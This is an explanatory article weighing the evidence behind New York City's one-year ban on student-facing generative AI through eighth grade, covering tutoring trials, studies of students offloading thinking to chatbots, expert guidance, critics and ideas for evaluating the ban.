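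| Coursemojo, United States | 4,816 sixth-graders in two studies | Standard English lessons | Higher state test scores | Funder not listed in Stanford's review |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Standard maths lessons | 0.258 | Google and Fab AI |

Coursemojo is an AI program that asks sixth-graders questions about their reading and comments on their writing. In two studies that did not assign students at random, its users scored about 8 and 10.5 points higher than other students on two state tests. In the second study, they did no better on another test, called MAP. If no company paid for this research, it is also evidence against the mayor's position.

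Mamdani therefore slightly overstated his case on middle schools. Independent researchers have found small gains there that may come mostly from ordinary practice. Google, which wants schools to adopt its Gemini chatbot, reported the biggest gain. Its result could still be correct, since the researchers announced their plan in advance and assigned students at random. Gemini may have done better than Khanmigo because teachers built lessons around it. But a New York school would need an independent trial before counting on the same gain.

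### AI that works through a human tutor

Some of the most promising results come from AI that advises an adult. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online maths session. Researchers tested it over two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 American students of various ages, at schools that receive federal money for serving many poor families. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Students of the weaker and less experienced tutors gained the most.

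The children never used the AI themselves, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to a tool like this, which would also preserve the human contact that officials value. The rules for staff allow AI for planning but don't mention live advice during a lesson.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that put a Google model into the chat-based tutoring on Eedi, a maths website, for 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The AI drafted messages, and an expert tutor reviewed each one before a student saw it. Students tutored this way later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had chatted with human tutors alone.

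That is an impressive comparison, because human tutoring is hard to beat. But the trial was small, the companies ran it, and the result doesn't show how the model would perform without a tutor checking its messages. A World Bank study in Nigeria has a similar limitation. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes it as a test of Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided after-school English classes, so the teacher and the extra class may have contributed to any gain.

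### Evidence that students skip the thinking

Officials have better evidence for their fear that AI lets students avoid thinking, though nearly all of it comes from teenagers and adults. In the best-known experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 Turkish high school students four 90-minute sessions of maths practice. Students who had an ordinary version of GPT-4 got better marks during practice, but on a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers reduced this harm.

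In England, researchers asked 344 students aged 14 and 15 to study two passages. Those who used only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, yet students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. If teenagers misjudge what helps them learn, a school can't judge a tool by whether students like it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A newer model would explain the passages better, but it would also be better at doing the students' work for them.

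The study most relevant to the city's middle schools used records from ALEKS, a maths program for students from fifth grade through college. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems about graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on unsupervised word problems. On supervised questions that tested what students remembered, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had an 80% chance of answering correctly would then have a 75% chance.

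The ALEKS students took shortcuts when nobody was watching. New York's ban applies in class, where a teacher is usually present, and does not cover homework. If students take most of their shortcuts at home, the ban will prevent only a small part of the harm that officials describe.

Among university students, the effect of AI on learning depends on how they use it. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. A week later, without AI, that group still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test than the rest. The gains lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things but faded for those who had used it to write for them.

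That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Only 9% of the AI users, or about seven people, relied on AI mainly to write. Because they chose to do so, they may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

Other studies of adults found clearer harm. Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those who worked without it, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. In an experiment with 55 university students and staff, 83% of those who wrote essays with a chatbot could not quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others.

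Teachers report something similar. In a poll that Axios cited, 54% of them said AI made critical thinking skills harder to build. These are opinions rather than measurements of students' skills, but teachers see more homework than researchers do.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. The Turkish experiment supports using tools that withhold answers. But in a 2026 experiment, American college students who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those whose chatbot gave encouragement and hints first. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when they have it produce their work, but that neither use has a consistent effect.

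### How far these results apply to younger children

A ten-year-old usually knows less than a college student, so she is less likely to notice a wrong answer or an explanation that misses the point. Some of the studies suggest that prior knowledge matters. Beginners in a Canadian programming course who had ChatGPT write whole solutions did well on the task but understood little of it. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained more. But among American undergraduates who studied machine learning with ChatGPT, those who knew more beforehand did not gain more.

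The English 14-year-olds are close in age to New York's seventh- and eighth-graders, so a similar result among those students would not be surprising. The studies have almost no bearing on six-year-olds who can't yet type a question. For children that young, officials are reasonably relying on general knowledge of child development, but that knowledge isn't evidence about AI.

Mamdani's kitchen comparison has the same weakness when applied to middle schoolers. He compared a six-year-old with a 16-year-old, but the ban ends when students are 13 or 14, and a 12-year-old can learn to fry an egg with an adult nearby. None of these studies identifies ninth grade as the point where AI becomes useful.

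Some of the clearest harm occurred among high school students, who may still use AI in New York. The city would answer that they will use only approved tools, for a short time and with a teacher present. That is a good argument, but it would also justify letting seventh-graders use AI under the same conditions.

### What Harvard and Brookings support

In November 2026, the Harvard Graduate School of Education released an online guide, Compass Collaborative's *AI Guidance by Age*. It explains how AI might help or hinder ten areas of development, such as numeracy and relationships, across eight age ranges. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that the effects can differ with a child's age and the skill involved.

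Harvard's researchers built a library of more than 5,000 papers, but many are about how people learn and develop in general, and only some are early research on AI. The researchers used both kinds to infer the most plausible effects, and they call each entry "a hypothesis, not a firm finding". They wrote mainly about learners without developmental disabilities, and most of the research on development comes from richer countries.

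The Harvard guide supports the mayor's general point that the right approach depends on age, but it doesn't support one rule for every student through eighth grade. A tool might help a ten-year-old with maths but hinder her writing, and the guide considers these uses separately, while the city's policy does not. The guide came out two months after the policy, so officials could not have relied on it.

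Nonie Lesaux, dean of the Harvard Graduate School of Education, said people were having to make decisions about AI "faster than the evidence" could keep up, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate School of Education Launches Initiative To Guide AI Use* (2026). City officials were in that position, because they had to choose a rule for six-year-olds with no rigorous study of children that age using a chatbot for schoolwork.

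The city cites a report by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*. In a tip sheet for parents, Brookings (2026) warns that AI that simply gives children the answer can diminish learning. It also warns that tools that talk to children in a highly personal way can make children dependent and weaken their relationships with parents and teachers. Both warnings match what officials said on 2 September.

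But Brookings also says that a good tool gives hints, asks guiding questions, makes the child attempt an answer and has her explain her reasoning before she moves on. In another sheet, with activities for ages 10 to 14, Brookings tells parents to notice when a child says "because that's what the AI said" instead of explaining her thinking. This advice assumes that children of that age will use AI and need help to use it well. It is more consistent with a rule about how tools work than with a ban on all of them, although a ban is much easier for a school system to apply while it can't yet evaluate how well a tool teaches.

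### Data, profit and phones

Privacy is a good reason to be careful with any classroom software, so it doesn't explain why the city singled out generative AI. A reading program without generative AI may still record children's voices, and a maths program may log every answer. State privacy law already applies to all of this software. Federal law protects children more strongly online until they turn 13, which is some reason for a stricter rule in the lower grades. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University told Klein that generative AI's need for data was a red flag for student privacy. She hoped a moratorium would lead to ideas for safe school products, because "right now, we're just not even close".

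Mamdani's point about profit is weaker as an argument against AI in particular. Publishers also sell textbooks for profit, Intel supplies one of the high school pilots, and a product can work even if a company makes money from it. But the profit motive is a good reason to distrust a company's own evidence, and the mayor has a lot of support on that point.

Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education. A meta-analysis pools many studies to estimate an overall effect. All 39 reached a favourable conclusion, but they had serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

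A still larger review, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, re-examined 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias, which arises when researchers publish favourable results more readily than disappointing ones. After correction for this bias, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of its apparent size, and the true figure could be close to zero. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly show a large benefit or a large harm. Excluding company-sponsored studies would not solve the problem, because publication bias can affect university research too.

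Brisport cited phones to argue for acting sooner, and was glad the city wasn't "waiting a decade again" to address AI. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy had made the same point in April, saying it took more than ten years to get phones out of schools (Gioino, 2026, *Mamdani to New York City kids*). Harvard's researchers compare AI with social media, which a generation grew up with before the long-term studies arrived. They expect settled evidence on AI and children's development to take a decade or more.

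The comparison is a fair reason to act before the evidence is certain. The ban may deprive some children of a tool that would have helped them that year. But the trials in middle schools suggest that most students would lose little, and the city can end a one-year ban more easily than it could undo years of lost practice.

### Critics who find the ban too blunt

Richard Buery of the Robin Hood Foundation called the policy "well-intentioned" but told Chalkbeat that a blanket ban through middle school was "not the right call". The ban does apply equally to a chatbot that writes essays and a tutor that only gives hints, although the Turkish students did much better with the tutor.

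The city could reply that it does not yet have a reliable way to tell good tools from bad ones. That justifies a pause, but the justification weakens each year the city fails to develop a way to do so.

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise, a former New York teacher and principal, called the ban a "knee-jerk reaction" to fears about AI. He told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI anyway, while "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer". For example, Alpha School, a private network that charges close to $65,000 a year at its campus in Manhattan's Financial District, teaches academic subjects for two hours a day with AI software, Gioino reports. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman has promoted it as a breakthrough. Alpha says its students rank in the top 1 or 2% nationally, but it doesn't have to report results to the state,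 and children whose families can pay that much would probably score well at most schools.

Brizard is right that the ban leaves access to AI up to families. Whether poorer children lose out depends on whether they would have benefited from using AI at school, and the evidence on that is thin. Walker and colleagues found little research on whether AI widens or narrows gaps between students. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, and in a study of university students learning to program, AI widened the gap between those who started out knowing less and the rest. If the same happened in New York's classrooms, AI could leave the children Brizard worries about further behind.

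His argument about learning how AI works is stronger, because a child whose parents never discuss AI may hear about it only at school. Teachers can still discuss it under the ban, though.

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology had many benefits for students with special needs and students learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out". New York's policy has exemptions for both groups. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, have called for high schools to require AI and computer science courses. The city's ban on AI use through eighth grade doesn't conflict with that, but its two short AI lessons a year are much less than the executives called for.

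### Critics who find it too weak

Fairplay and the AIM coalition, which includes Kelly Clancy's group, want a longer ban with fewer exceptions. Fairplay called the policy "too short-term" and said it didn't address racial bias or AI's effects on the environment. In April, Fairplay led more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy groups in asking for a five-year moratorium in every grade, according to Gioino.

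Their case for including high schools is stronger than officials have acknowledged, because much of the evidence of harm comes from students of that age. But in the same research, older students also learned more with some tools, which makes a complete ban hard to defend. A tenth-grader will soon use AI at college or at work, and a few supervised minutes a week carry less risk than unlimited chatbot use at home. The law also requires most of the disability exceptions.

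The concern about bias is fair, since the city can't yet check AI tools for it. A longer ban would protect students from biased tools for longer, but it wouldn't give the city a way to identify them. The environmental objection applies equally to teachers' use of AI, which the ban barely restricts.

Keri Rodrigues, who leads the National Parents Union, told Klein that the policy was "a political mess" and that parents had been promised a voice but got a finished policy. The city invited comments in the spring but never published a draft of the September rules for parents to comment on.

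### Why the city chose one year

When a reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen one year instead of the two that parents and advocates wanted, he said the city needed a set period to evaluate the results. He criticised other large policy decisions as made for the sake of profit or speed.

Officials have less than a full year to gather evidence, because the Coalition's report is due in April, about seven months after schools opened. The Khanmigo trial took two school years, even with a research plan in place. Advocates who want two years are right that the city can't both develop a good way to test classroom AI and carry out the testing before next summer.

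Outside research may provide evidence sooner than the city's own schools do. The Stanford team found 32 new rigorous studies in the nine months to June 2026, more than it had found in total before then, and it plans another full review in spring 2027. By the time officials decide, they could know considerably more about middle schools, even if they have learned nothing from the city's own. Deciding yearly lets them take new findings into account.

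A second year of the ban would be more useful if the city used it to run trials. Without trials, officials would know little more about New York's children after two years than after one.

### What a year without a comparison group can show

The city banned student-facing AI through eighth grade in every school at once, so no similar group of students kept access for comparison. Officials plan to evaluate the high school pilots, but they haven't described an evaluation of the ban.

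Both officials and the ban's opponents would struggle to tell whether the ban had caused a change in test scores next spring. Suppose the share of fourth-graders who pass the state maths test rises from 50% to 53%. The city's limits on laptops, which began in the same month as the ban, could have contributed, as could the state's phone ban, which began only a year earlier. The test may also have been slightly easier, or this year's fourth-graders may have been stronger from the start.

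The ban itself is also likely to have little effect. According to LA School Report, a Stanford centre studied an AI tutoring program in two districts and found that students averaged about two minutes in one and five in the other, though they were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week. If New York's children used AI that little, the ban would hardly change their scores, whether AI had been good or bad for them. Nobody can check whether they did, because the city had little hard data on how much AI its schools were using before the ban.

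Officials could still compare schools that lost an AI maths program in September with similar schools that never had one. If scores rose by three points in the first group and four in the second, the one-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much losing the program reduced students' gains. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial but much better than comparing this year's scores with last year's. The city would need to know which schools used which products, and its unpublished summer survey may contain at least some of that information.

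A lottery would give a clearer result. In autumn 2027, officials could let sixth- to eighth-grade teachers in 60 volunteer schools apply to use one well-designed AI maths tutor, then allow it in 30 schools chosen at random and keep the ban in the other 30. All the students would take the same test without AI at the end of the year. Observers could also record how much the children talked to their teachers and each other, since officials banned AI partly to protect those conversations.
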